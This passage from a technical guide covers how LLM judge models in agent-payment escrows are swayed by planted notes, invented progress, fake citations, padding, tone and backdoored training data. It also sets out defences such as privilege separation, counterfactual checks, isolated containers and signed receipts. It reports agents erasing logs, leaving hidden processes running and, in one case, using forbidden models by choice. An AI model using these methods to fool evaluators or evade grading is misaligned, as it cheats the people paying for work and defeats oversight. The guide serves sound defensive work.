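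Inventing progress worked best, raising GPT-4o's false-positive rate (the share of failed tasks it marked as successes) by 27.3 percentage points, from roughly 29% to 56%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" refers to relative increases like this one. Relative figures can also make small changes look large. Blaming the website more than doubled o4-mini's rate, but the increase was only 7.5 points. Changing only the style typically added five to ten points. A judge model's performance on the original records was a poor predictor of how much the rewriting would sway it.

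Warning the judge model not to trust the agent's reasoning cut GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18. Stronger measures of this kind also raised the rate at which models missed real successes, typically by 10 to 20 points. In an escrow, each missed success would be a wrongful refusal. The researchers suspect that the warnings make a model stricter without making it better at telling real progress from invented progress.

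A judge model can be swayed even when it can check the work itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, then falsely told them that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a firm conclusion. This claim overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one test, the judge model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, but still failed the work in deference to the supposed expert.

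That pattern was typical of the two Claude models in the study. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the model investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. Telling such a model to investigate harder may not help, since both models reversed more often in runs where they took more steps.

A client may be better placed than a provider to use the false note. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to get good work rejected than to get bad work approved, and the client gains from a rejection. The note also had about twice the effect in the operator's instructions or a closing message as it had inside the record of the agent's work. A provider can normally write only in that record, but a client may be able to get text into the instructions if the evaluator pastes the client's brief there.

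Fake citations can still sway newer judge models. Subramanian found that adding them to an answer changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-writing judge model tested, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. One variant, which used quotations, usually failed a check that the answer's substance was unchanged, so its results are unreliable. The effect of fake citations is the most worrying recent finding for a battery report, whose value depends entirely on its sources.

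### Padding, length and tone

Li and colleagues tried to raise the score of a flawed answer on PAI-Judge, a commercial evaluation service from Alibaba Cloud that scores answers from zero to ten. Six attacks they had used elsewhere barely moved the score. Having a model rewrite the answer repeatedly, using the returned scores as a guide, produced no stable gain. They then left the errors in place and appended repetitive text unrelated to the task. The overall score varied between about four and eight, depending on the length of this padding. On the more advanced PAI-Judge Plus, it fell to about one at some lengths and reached about eight at 2,000 characters.

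This was a single answer, so it shows that padding can work on a commercial service but not how often. Because the scores were erratic, a provider with one attempt could easily fail, but one with twenty would probably succeed at least once.

Among newer models, the effect of length depends on the test. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate. In a different set of pairs, making the worse answer longer changed at most 6% of verdicts.

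Tone had a far larger effect. When Subramanian presented the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone, 58% to 91% of verdicts by the text-writing models changed, and two auditor models confirmed that most of the rewrites had kept the substance. Few providers are likely to write an angry battery report, but the result shows how much presentation alone can hurt a correct answer's chances. A test therefore has to include good work written without any effort to impress.

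### Which results may no longer hold

Much of the evidence comes from models that few operators would choose today. For example, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) still includes GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The table shows the older results next to those for the newest models in these studies.

| Manipulation | Older models | GPT-5.6 and the Claude 5.5 models |
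|---|---|---|
| Planted note or instruction | GPT-5's scores rose in 82.8% of cases | 0.4–2.3% of right verdicts reversed |
| Empty cue | Approved by GPT-4o 14.6% of the time | Not tested |
| False account of progress | GPT-4o's false-positive rate up 27 points | Not tested directly; fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts |
| Extra length | One answer on PAI-Judge rose from about 4 to 8 | From almost no effect to 11 points of accuracy |
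| Emotional tone | Not tested | 58–91% of verdicts changed |

The high success rates for simple planted notes are probably out of date for large models. The rates for empty cues may be too, but that is a guess because Subramanian added text only to complete answers. A planted note still reversed over three-quarters of the correct verdicts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small, recent model that is cheap to run. The low figures for large models also come from fixed texts that nobody adjusted after seeing them fail.

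### Building the pairs

Since the model, the template and the type of work all change the result, published rates can't replace a test of the evaluator that will decide the job. The basic method is to hold the facts constant, vary the presentation and see whether the verdict moves. For battery reports, it could go like this:

1. Collect 300 reports that meet the acceptance condition and 300 that don't, as determined by people who know the market.
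2. Write two versions of each report with the same findings. One is plain. The other has a confident summary, claims of checks that nobody made, extra pages or a planted note.
3. Ask someone who did not write the versions to confirm that the findings match.
4. Run both versions through the whole evaluator, with the same model, template, settings and pass mark that real jobs will use.
5. Record every approval, rejection and missing verdict, and count the changes separately for good and bad reports.

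*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software the team built at RAND to automate much of this testing. The software changes the layout, wording or length of an answer and checks whether the verdict stays the same. On two of the three benchmarks where the team ran these checks, judge models did worst when only blank lines, spaces or indentation had changed.

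Their experience also shows why the third step matters. When the software edited records of agents' work to introduce faults, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records before using them. If a rewrite accidentally removes a sales figure, a changed verdict is a correct response to the missing information.

The test also needs pairs in which the facts differ and the presentation stays the same. Otherwise an evaluator that rejects everything would get a perfect result, because its verdict never changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 493 pairs of responses, one written to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. A small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in the right direction for only 37.7% of pairs. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4% and changed its verdict in the wrong direction in 17.8%. To test for padding, *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences from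 the answer, so the longer version is strictly worse and its score should not rise.

Some verdicts will change even when the input stays the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. Both answers in each pair were good and closely matched, so verdicts should vary less in clearer cases, but an operator still has to measure this variation by running identical files more than once.

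After running the fixed pairs, testers should be able to adapt their attacks to the judge's responses. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), for example, a second model reads the verdict and its reasons, writes a new argument for the opposite verdict, and tries again for up to ten turns. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, an adaptive search was the strongest attack on four of five judge models, with a success rate of up to 73.8%. The PAI-Judge case is a smaller example of why adapting matters, since an operator who stopped after the six standard attacks would have concluded that the service was safe. Testers for the battery job should see whatever a real provider would see, including any score and explanation given with a rejection.

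Any change to the model, template, rubric or pass mark calls for a new test. Mistral-7B went from 37.5% to 96.3% when only the template changed. The operator should hold back some pairs for retesting, since a template tuned on one set may do well only on that set. Retesting is harder with hosted services. Li and colleagues could not see which version of the underlying model PAI-Judge was using, and a customer in that position can only repeat the test on a schedule.

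### What the counts can prove

Suppose the evaluator rejects 300 bad reports in their plain version and still rejects all 300 when testers dress them up. The true rate of wrongful approval through dressing up could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no approvals in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

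(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Small tests prove very little. Dev and colleagues used only 10 to 16 samples per test, to save money and reviewers' time. Even a perfect score on ten samples is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. For larger tests with no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

Each of the 300 trials must use a bad report that the evaluator rejects in its plain version, because only then could dressing it up win a wrongful approval. If the evaluator already approves 20% of plain bad reports, the operator needs 375 bad reports to get 300 usable ones. Bounding the rate of wrongful refusals requires a separate set of good reports. Testing 300 variations of a single report does not give 300 independent trials, because whatever protects the evaluator on that report may be missing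 on the next one.

Usually some verdicts will change, and the operator has to separate manipulation from noise. Suppose the test of 600 reports gives these invented results:

| | Approved in both versions | Approved only when dressed up | Approved only when plain | Rejected in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 bad reports | 20 | 15 | 5 | 260 |
| 300 good reports | 240 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

If presentation made no difference, verdicts would be equally likely to change in either direction. Among the bad reports, 15 verdicts changed to approval and 5 changed to rejection. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so presentation probably matters. Dressing up the bad reports raised their approval rate from 8.3% (25 of 300) to 11.7% (35 of 300).

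The good reports split 30 to 10 in favor of the dressed-up versions, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. Plain good reports pass 83.3% of the time and dressed-up ones 90%. With 970 USDC at stake, an honest provider who writes plainly loses about 65 USDC per job on average compared with one who dresses up the report. The effect is larger for good reports than for bad ones, so an operator who tested only bad reports would have missed it.

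### Repeated attempts

Even a 1% chance of wrongful approval becomes large over many attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The next table shows how a limit on attempts changes that chance for a worthless report that costs nothing to produce and pays 970 USDC if it passes, assuming the provider stops at the first approval.

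| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one approval | Average income for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 USDC |
| 3 | 3.0% | 29 USDC |
| 10 | 9.6% | 93 USDC |
| 100 | 63.4% | 615 USDC |

Honest work on the same job earns 670 USDC, so if each attempt has a 1% chance of wrongful approval, cheating earns less in every row of the table, though only slightly less in the last. ERC-8183 allows one attempt per job because a rejection is final. Letting providers revise and resubmit helps honest ones fix minor mistakes, but it also gives dishonest ones more attempts, which moves them down the table. To allow ten attempts and keep the total chance of wrongful approval below 1%, the operator needs a rate of about 0.1% per attempt. Demonstrating that rate takes roughly 3,000 trials with no wrongful approvals.

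Real attempts are rarely independent. A planted note that fails once will probably fail again, so 63% is too high for a provider who keeps sending the same file. A provider who learns from each rejection can do better than 63%, particularly if the evaluator returns detailed scores.

A limit per job also leaves the provider free to try other jobs. It can send worthless reports to 100 different clients, and if each report has a 1% chance of passing, it can expect one client to pay. A limit per address won't stop this, because new addresses cost nothing.

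The limit fails if the provider can practise in private. Anyone who knows the judge model and the template can run thousands of attempts on a copy and submit only the version that passed, so the operator would see one submission and one approval. Practice may help even without the exact model. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, 50.5% to 62.6% of successful attacks on one open model also worked on another.

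## Keeping submissions away from the evaluator's instructions, evidence and machine

A provider that can practise on a copy of the judge model may eventually find a report that wrongly passes, so it helps to limit what such a report can do. In a badly built evaluator, the submission could change the grading instructions, supply the only evidence for its own claims, or tamper with the grading server. A separate set of measures deals with each of these problems, and a fourth set deals with a judge model that someone corrupted before the job began.

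### Separating instructions from submitted text

Some evaluators don't separate the submission from the judge's instructions at all. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, reports that WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, pasted the agent's answer straight into the judge model's prompt for some tasks. Nothing marked where the rubric ended and the answer began. A single call to the judge decided the result, so one successful injection could change it.

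Putting markers around the answer takes little effort and is worth doing, but the model still reads everything as one sequence. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve defences, including one that marks untrusted text, by adapting to each. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, filters recognise injections by their command-like wording, so they miss submissions that shift the verdict through content alone. The same paper found that attacks through the system prompt, which is reserved for the operator, were considerably more effective than attacks through submitted content. The client's brief therefore belongs with the untrusted text, even if it looks official.

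Instructions can also be hidden in web-page comments and invisible characters, which don't appear on screen but reach a model that reads the source (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, *The Devil is in the Context*, 2026). One remedy is to convert every file to plain text in a standard form before a model reads it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes doing this for grant applications and recording apparent injection attempts as part of the assessment. For the battery report, a recorded attempt should lead to human review rather than rejection, because the provider may have quoted a web page without noticing the instructions in it.

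The rubric needs protection too, because two providers may face different standards if the judge model interprets the rubric afresh for each report. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system that fixes the interpretation in advance. A model turns the written rubric into a checklist once, and RULERS stores the checklist with a hash and reuses it unchanged. For each text, the judge model marks every item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites the passages it relied on. Code checks the citations against the text, and a formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples turns the marks into a score.

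On student essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders from 0.44 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did less well on summaries, where another method beat it when the judge was a Llama model. These tests used ordinary texts, so they don't measure resistance to attack. A provider can't alter a locked checklist but can still mislead the model that fills it in. A citation check only confirms that a sentence appears in the report, so a sentence in the report with an invented sales figure would pass.

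A stricter approach keeps the submission away from the model that makes the decision. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two models. The first reads the untrusted text and can pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The second acts on those values and never sees the text. In the paper's shopping agent, the first model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the second model uses the median scores. A score can't contain an instruction, so commands planted in the reviews never reached the second model.

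This barrier protects an evaluator less than it protects a shopping agent. An evaluator's output is a single yes or no, so an attacker doesn't need to get a command past the barrier. If a planted note gets the first model to report a quality score of 10, the 10 passes through and the provider gets paid. Jacob and colleagues leave false information out of their threat model. Chang and colleagues classify such attacks as "content-only manipulation" and point out that limits on a model's actions don't stop them.

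The first model should therefore report facts that code can check. For the battery report, it could return each seller's sales figure and the position of its source in the list of references, and code could then look up the web address. If a planted note makes the model report a false sales figure, the figure will probably not match the source. In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, the first model similarly returns only a file's number, and code looks up the file name.

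The model that reads the report needs no tools and no access to the signing key. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "quarantined" model of this kind, which can only process text. A second model, which has tools, handles the first model's results by reference without reading them.

If a model does need tools, it matters when it loses them. Dongol studied agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, under a monitor that can withdraw tools. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that an injection cannot leak anything the plan would not have revealed anyway if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets. Withdrawing tools later can fail. In one of Dongol's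 examples, an agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages. Before that, an injection in the email can make the agent send the secret.

An evaluator holds confidential material, such as held-back test reports and other providers' unpublished work. The theorem is a good reason to remove the judge model's tools before it opens the battery report. The theorem does not cover the accuracy of the verdict, and a model with no tools can still return a wrong answer.

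### Judging the same work against a false answer

If a judge model approves a submission no matter what the correct answer is, it can't be checking the submission against that answer. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, built a test on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Give the judge model the question, the true answer and the submission, and ask whether the submission is correct.
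2. If the model approves, replace the true answer with an unrelated false one and tell the model that this is the only correct answer.
3. Ask it to judge the same submission again.
4. Accept the submission only if the model now rejects it. Two approvals indicate an attack.

Suppose the question is which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics. An honest submission of "Salt Lake City" passes when the evaluator's prompt gives the true answer and fails when the prompt gives "Penguin" as the answer. A submission that passes whatever answer the prompt gives is what Liu and colleagues call a *blind attack*. Their attack submitted a reworded version of the question as the answer.

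They tested seven judge models on 600 such attacks and 600 correct answers. The table shows how many of each the models accepted with the ordinary check alone and with both checks.

| Judge model | Attacks accepted: ordinary check | Attacks accepted: both checks | Correct answers accepted: ordinary check | Correct answers accepted: both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
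| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Mistral-7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

The method worked well on the stronger models and poorly on most of the small ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few attacks, but it also rejected 479 of the 600 correct answers.

These figures probably overstate both how dangerous the attack is and how well the defence works. The ordinary prompt told the model to approve an input that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The second prompt told it to approve inputs that rephrase the question, so it was close to a detector built for this one attack. Liu and colleagues switched to rewording because modern models had resisted direct injections in early trials, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method detects other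 attacks.

The method's design leaves it unable to catch some attacks. Chang and colleagues warn that a planted instruction can be written to take effect only under a certain condition, so a test that doesn't meet the condition won't reveal it. A submission whose instruction took effect only in the first check would look like an honest answer. The method also misses plausible false facts if the evaluator's reference contains the same falsehood, because the submission then matches the supposed truth and fails against the fake. The second check runs only after an approval, so the method can't detect a client's attempt to get good work rejected.

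The method also requires a known answer, which a market report as a whole doesn't have, but its individual claims do. Code can compare sales figures without a model, but claims in words are harder to check. If the report says that a source expects battery prices to fall, the evaluator could ask the judge model whether this agrees with the source's statement, and then ask again with the statement reversed. A model that reports agreement both times is either making a mistake or being manipulated. Nobody appears to have tested this variation.

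Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many claims. GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 600 correct answers as attacks, or about 3.2%. If an honest report contained ten such claims and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.032)^10 ≈ 28%.

An evaluator that rejected every flagged report would therefore reject more than a quarter of honest ones, so it is better to send flagged claims to a person.

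### Gathering evidence independently

Invented accounts of progress can mislead a judge model, but the model can also misjudge an accurate transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests under a written company policy. Im ran 2,160 conversations for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and recorded every change the agents made to the database. In one, a customer asked to cancel a flight reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge model passed it.

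The main judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript and tool calls of every episode twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with an answer key, in only 56.2%. An operator who measured only consistency would have thought the model very reliable. Most of the disagreements came from the judge passing episodes that the benchmark failed, which it did for 929 of 1,007 such episodes.

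An answer key can also be wrong, so two people independently labelled 120 of the episodes and then settled their disagreements. They confirmed 11 *forbidden writes*, in which the agent changed the database when it should not have. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 when it read shortened transcripts and 10 when it read full ones. Im also tried stronger judge models, gave each one the policy document, and compared them with a simple rule that uses no model and checks whether the task called for a database change and whether one took place.

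| Evaluator, with full transcripts for the judge models | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule on recorded writes | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's answer key | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made little difference to the weaker models. It made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it caught every forbidden write but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged fully correct.

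The rule's perfect score on forbidden writes was guaranteed, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if an unexpected change had taken place, and the rule flags every unexpected change. The rule also used information from the answer key that the judge models lacked, namely whether each task called for a change.

The check is also narrow. People found the agent's decision about changing data wrong in 53 of the 120 episodes, and the rule caught 24 of them. In most of the 29 it missed, the agent should have changed data but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. The judge models' failure on forbidden writes is the more informative result, although it is based on only 11 cases, labelled by Im and a colleague.

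The rule worked because it used a database record instead of inferring the agent's actions from the conversation. The battery job has no such database, but the evaluator can build a record by opening the cited pages itself and saving dated copies. It also needs a standard for what the job required, just as the rule needed to know whether a change was due. That standard is the client's acceptance condition, which calls for a sourced 2025 figure for each of the ten largest sellers.

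Im also tested *gates*, which check a change before it reaches the database. The first gate had a model verify each change, the second let the agent correct a rejected change, and the third ended the episode if the correction failed. Without gates, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), nearly all of them for the airline. The gates did not significantly reduce this rate. There were some signs that they made outcomes worse in the shop, but these were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

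The likely cause was a programming decision to show the verifying model only the 20 most recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters, and to reduce that to eight messages if the total was too long. In one episode, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order. The order's status began at character 950 of a 1,304-character record, so the verifier never saw it. The verifier rejected the change five times, and the gate blocked the change. In another episode, the eight-message window left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Im traced this fault in two episodes but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains.

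A market report can easily run to 50,000 characters, so the same mistake could cost an honest provider 970 USDC. The evaluator should log the exact text each model receives. If any of the text was cut off, it should treat the run as failed and repeat it before the deadline.

### Isolating the machine

Evidence that the evaluator gathers is of little use if the provider can edit it afterwards. This is a particular problem with software, because testing it means running the provider's code. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a benchmark where agents build parts of AI systems, such as a training program or a server for a language model.

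The researchers began with Harbor, a common evaluation framework. Harbor has the agent work in a restricted container, an isolated computing environment, and grades the result in a second container with more privileges. They asked three models to propose ways of cheating and a fourth to carry them out. Many of the attacks worked, and all six tasks were vulnerable. The grading container had to run the submitted code, which then had the grader's privileges and could read hidden answers or alter scores. Some agents left a program running after their working time ended, and others replaced a standard software package with a doctored copy.

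Adding a judge model to inspect the agents' files did not solve the problem. Agents could write to their own activity logs, so they broke the rules and then erased the evidence. Submitted code could also reach the grading process and change the judge model's prompt or bypass the model. In other cases, without tampering with anything, the agent left an innocent explanation for its suspicious actions in files that the judge model had to read, and the judge model accepted the explanation.

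Zhou and colleagues then extended Harbor with five safeguards and called the result Breakwater:

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compare fingerprints of the installed programs before and after the agent works | Doctored software packages |
| Send all calls to outside models through a router that blocks unauthorised ones | Secret help from other models |
| Stop every running program when the agent's time ends | Hidden programs that interfere with grading |
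| Keep a log outside the container that the agent cannot read or write | Erased or rewritten evidence |
| Run submitted code in a third container with restricted privileges | Access to the answers, the scores and the judge model |

Breakwater caught every attack the researchers list, including the planted explanations. An explanation is less persuasive when the judge model can compare it with a log that the agent did not write. But the researchers designed the safeguards after seeing the attacks, so the result doesn't show how Breakwater would do against an attacker who knows how it works. The agents had also been told to cheat, so the success of their attacks is a poor guide to how often agents cheat by choice. At least one agent, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did cheat by choice in an informal run of an earlier version, testing its work on models it was not allowed to use.

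Even a written report can compromise the machine it is opened on, because a spreadsheet can contain macros and a malformed PDF can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. The evaluation company can open the provider's file in a throwaway container that has no network connection and no keys, and allow only plain text to leave it. The company should keep the signing key on a different machine.

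These measures protect the evaluator from the provider but not from the evaluation company, which controls all the containers and the log. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software running on it, partly addresses this problem.

### Knowing where the judge model comes from

A judge model can be faulty before it reads any reports. In *BADJUDGE* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues measured how far a hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, can move a judge model's scores. They took training examples of answers rated from one to five, inserted a rare word into some of the answers and changed their ratings to five. They then trained Mistral-7B on the full set, including the unaltered examples.

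Poisoning 1% of the examples raised the attacker's average score from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge model gave the top score 81.2% of the time. This required full control over the training data. The next table shows the results with less control, when the researchers poisoned 10% of the examples.

| What the attacker controlled | Average score before | Average score after | Share of top scores after |
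|---|---|---|---|
| The text, the ratings and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |
| The text and the ratings | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Only the text | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.3% |

The last row represents someone who posts web pages hoping they end up in a training set. This attacker's average score stayed well below a pass mark of three or four, and it did not rise when the trigger was a writing style or sentence structure instead of a rare word. The risk is more serious when an evaluator uses a ready-made judge model downloaded from a public library, or one trained on ratings from unknown people.

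Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the backdoor. In the case with full control, the judge model agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 42.5% of normal answers before the poisoning and 45% after. The accuracy of the other poisoned models varied more, and some got visibly worse. A sharp drop is therefore a warning sign, but stable accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor.

Tong and colleagues had the most success with a defence called *model merging*. They averaged the internal numbers, or weights, of two judge models trained from the same original. This cut the share of top scores from 93.8% to zero and the average score from 4.90 to 1.62, even though both models contained the backdoor. Merging probably weakens the association between the trigger and the score. It barely reduced the modest gain from the weakest attack, and the researchers tested it only on small models. An evaluation company that rents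 a hosted model can't use merging because it doesn't have the weights.

With an open model, the company can store a hash of the weights and refuse to run any that don't match. This detects a swapped model but not a backdoor that was there from the start, so the company also needs to know who trained the model and whose ratings they used. With a hosted model, the company can record the version name, but it has to trust the developer about whether the model has changed and how it was trained.

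The company can also start the judge model without notes on every job, so that nothing an earlier provider planted carries over.

### A design for the battery report

The table shows how the evaluation company could combine these measures for the 1,000 USDC job. Three separate models, none with tools or keys, handle untrusted text, and ordinary code does everything else.

| Component | May read | May write |
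|---|---|---|
| File converter, in a throwaway container | The submitted file | Plain text; a warning about hidden text |
| Extraction model | The plain text | A fixed form: a figure for each seller and the number of its source |
| Page fetcher | The web addresses in the list of references | Dated copies of the pages |
| Source model | One saved page at a time, and the name of one seller | The 2025 figure on that page, or "not found" |
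| Comparison code | The two models' forms | Match, mismatch or missing, for each seller |
| Analysis model | The locked checklist and the report's price analysis | A mark for each item, with passage numbers |
| Decision code | The comparison results, the marks and any warnings | Approve, reject or refer to a person |
| Signing service | The decision, the job number and the hash of the report | An approval or rejection sent to the escrow |
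| External log | Everything that the other components receive and produce | New entries only |

The provider can write to only two places, the submitted file and any web page it controls. The client can write the brief, which a person turns into the checklist and the fixed form before the job starts. Both sides can then agree on a hash of the checklist before the client funds the job. Sun and colleagues similarly had task inputs committed before funding in some of their escrow tests.

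Suppose the provider has again invented the figures for four of the ten sellers and cited real pages that don't contain them. The extraction model fills in ten figures. The source model, which isn't given the report, finds six of them on the saved pages and returns "not found" for the other four. The decision code requires all ten figures to match, so it rejects the report even if the price analysis got high marks.

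Planted text in the report might get the extraction model to record different figures, but those figures would still have to match the saved pages. Planted text on a web page reaches only the source model, and only while it is reading that page. The source model could harm an honest provider by misreading a complicated table, so the company may prefer to have a person check any report with only one or two mismatches. It has to leave time for this before the job expires.

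The invented figures would still match the cited source if the provider cited a website it controls. The acceptance condition can make this harder by requiring company filings, official statistics or other sources that the client names in advance, but those sources may not include sales figures for smaller sellers.

The price analysis is also still open to manipulation. The analysis model has to read the provider's own prose to judge it, and a confident tone or a fake citation may raise the marks it gives. The locked checklist and the model's lack of tools limit the damage to those marks. The marks can still be wrong, so this part of the evaluator most needs testing with plain and embellished versions of the same report.

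## Making payment depend on checks and proofs

The battery evaluator's last step is a signing service that sends an approval or rejection to the escrow. Anyone with the signing key can skip the saved pages, the locked checklist and the comparison code, and still release the 1,000 USDC. To prevent this, the client needs an escrow that releases the payment only if the checks have passed.

### Splitting the acceptance condition

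The client first splits the acceptance condition into single requirements and notes the evidence a program would need to decide each one. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes such a list for rules about agents' conduct. One rule requires every payment to go to an approved merchant and stay under a cap. The evidence is the merchant and the amount, and whoever sets up the rule supplies the approved merchants and the cap. If nobody can name the evidence for a requirement, that requirement needs judgment.

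| Requirement for the battery report | Evidence | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sellers, each with a 2025 sales figure and a source | The completed form | Program |
| Each figure appears in its source | Copies of the sources, and the exact passage for each figure | Program |
| The ten sellers are the largest | A ranking that the client named in advance | Program with the ranking, otherwise a judge |
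| The report explains where prices are heading | None that a program can use | Judge model or person |

A smart contract can't open a web page, so a check against the live web needs somebody trusted to fetch the pages. The client can avoid this by choosing the sources itself, for example ten company filings, and storing their hashes with the job before funding it. Anyone who has the filings can then run the check and get the same result.

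ERC-8183 pays a job in full or refunds it in full. The client can put both parts into one job and require both to pass, or it can open two jobs, say 700 USDC for the figures and 300 for the analysis. Ignoring fees, the provider receives:

| Situation | One job | Two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figures, and a planted note wins over the judge model | 0 | 300 |
| Sound figures, poor analysis, accurate judge model | 0 | 700 |
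| Sound report, but the judge model returns nothing | 0 | 700 |

With two jobs, a silent or corrupt judge can withhold only 300 USDC. The client may pay for an analysis of false figures, but it can prevent this by making that payment depend on proof that the figures passed.

### The fields of a receipt

That proof is a *receipt*, a record that binds a verdict to one task, one deliverable, one acceptance condition and the evidence used. Sun and colleagues describe a guarantee as a record with ten fields. The table shows each field's value for the battery report and an example of what could happen if the code that releases the money ignored that field.

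| Field | Battery report | If the payment code ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "Meets the acceptance condition" | A receipt for mere delivery releases the money |
| Subject | The provider's address | Somebody else collects on the provider's work |
| Task | Hash of the job's terms and number | The provider reuses an approval from a cheap job |
| Result | Hash of the report | The provider swaps the file after approval |
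| Acceptance condition | Hash of the locked checklist | The evaluator applies an easier standard |
| Evidence | Comparison results, saved sources, marks | A bare "yes" is enough |
| Assumptions | "The chip maker's signing key is safe" | The contract accepts evidence from hardware that attackers have broken |
| Validity interval | Until two days before the job expires | An outdated approval still pays |
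| Bound | At most 1% wrongful approvals in testing | An untested evaluator counts as much as a tested one |
| Producer | The evaluation company's signature | Anyone can write a receipt |

The decision in the receipt needs a third value besides yes and no. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a verifier that returns Pass, Invalid or Inconclusive for each claim about an evaluation of agents. Zhu and Chang committed to a list of 30 runs before starting any of them. When they withheld the final receipt of one run, the verifier returned Inconclusive for coverage, because the list showed that a receipt was missing. An evaluation company could commit to its runs in the same way, which would make it harder to judge a report five times and show the client only the most convenient verdict.

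### Checking the receipt before the money moves

ERC-8183 already has a place to record a receipt. With each approval or rejection, the evaluator can send a *reason*, such as a hash of its evidence, and the escrow publishes it. The field is optional, and the escrow never examines the evidence behind the hash. An evaluator could attach the hash of a receipt showing that four sales figures failed, approve the report anyway, and the escrow would still pay out the client's 1,000 USDC. The client might use the receipt to prove misconduct later, but that wouldn't stop the payment.

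Sun and colleagues simulated this problem and several repairs in 840 runs, combining eight arrangements of verification and payment with seven sets of rules and 15 conditions, including forged signatures, swapped outputs and silent evaluators. In some arrangements, one blockchain verified an objective task and another paid for it after checking only that funds had arrived. In each of these arrangements, two repairs each stopped the same nine payments that lacked a valid, matching acceptance. The complete receipt was checked by the paying side in one repair and by the verifying side in the other, which then issued a payment authorisation for that task alone.

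The payment code has to check that the receipt is valid at the moment of payment. In one simulated delay, a receipt arrived in its last valid step, and the payment attempt came one step later, after the receipt had expired.

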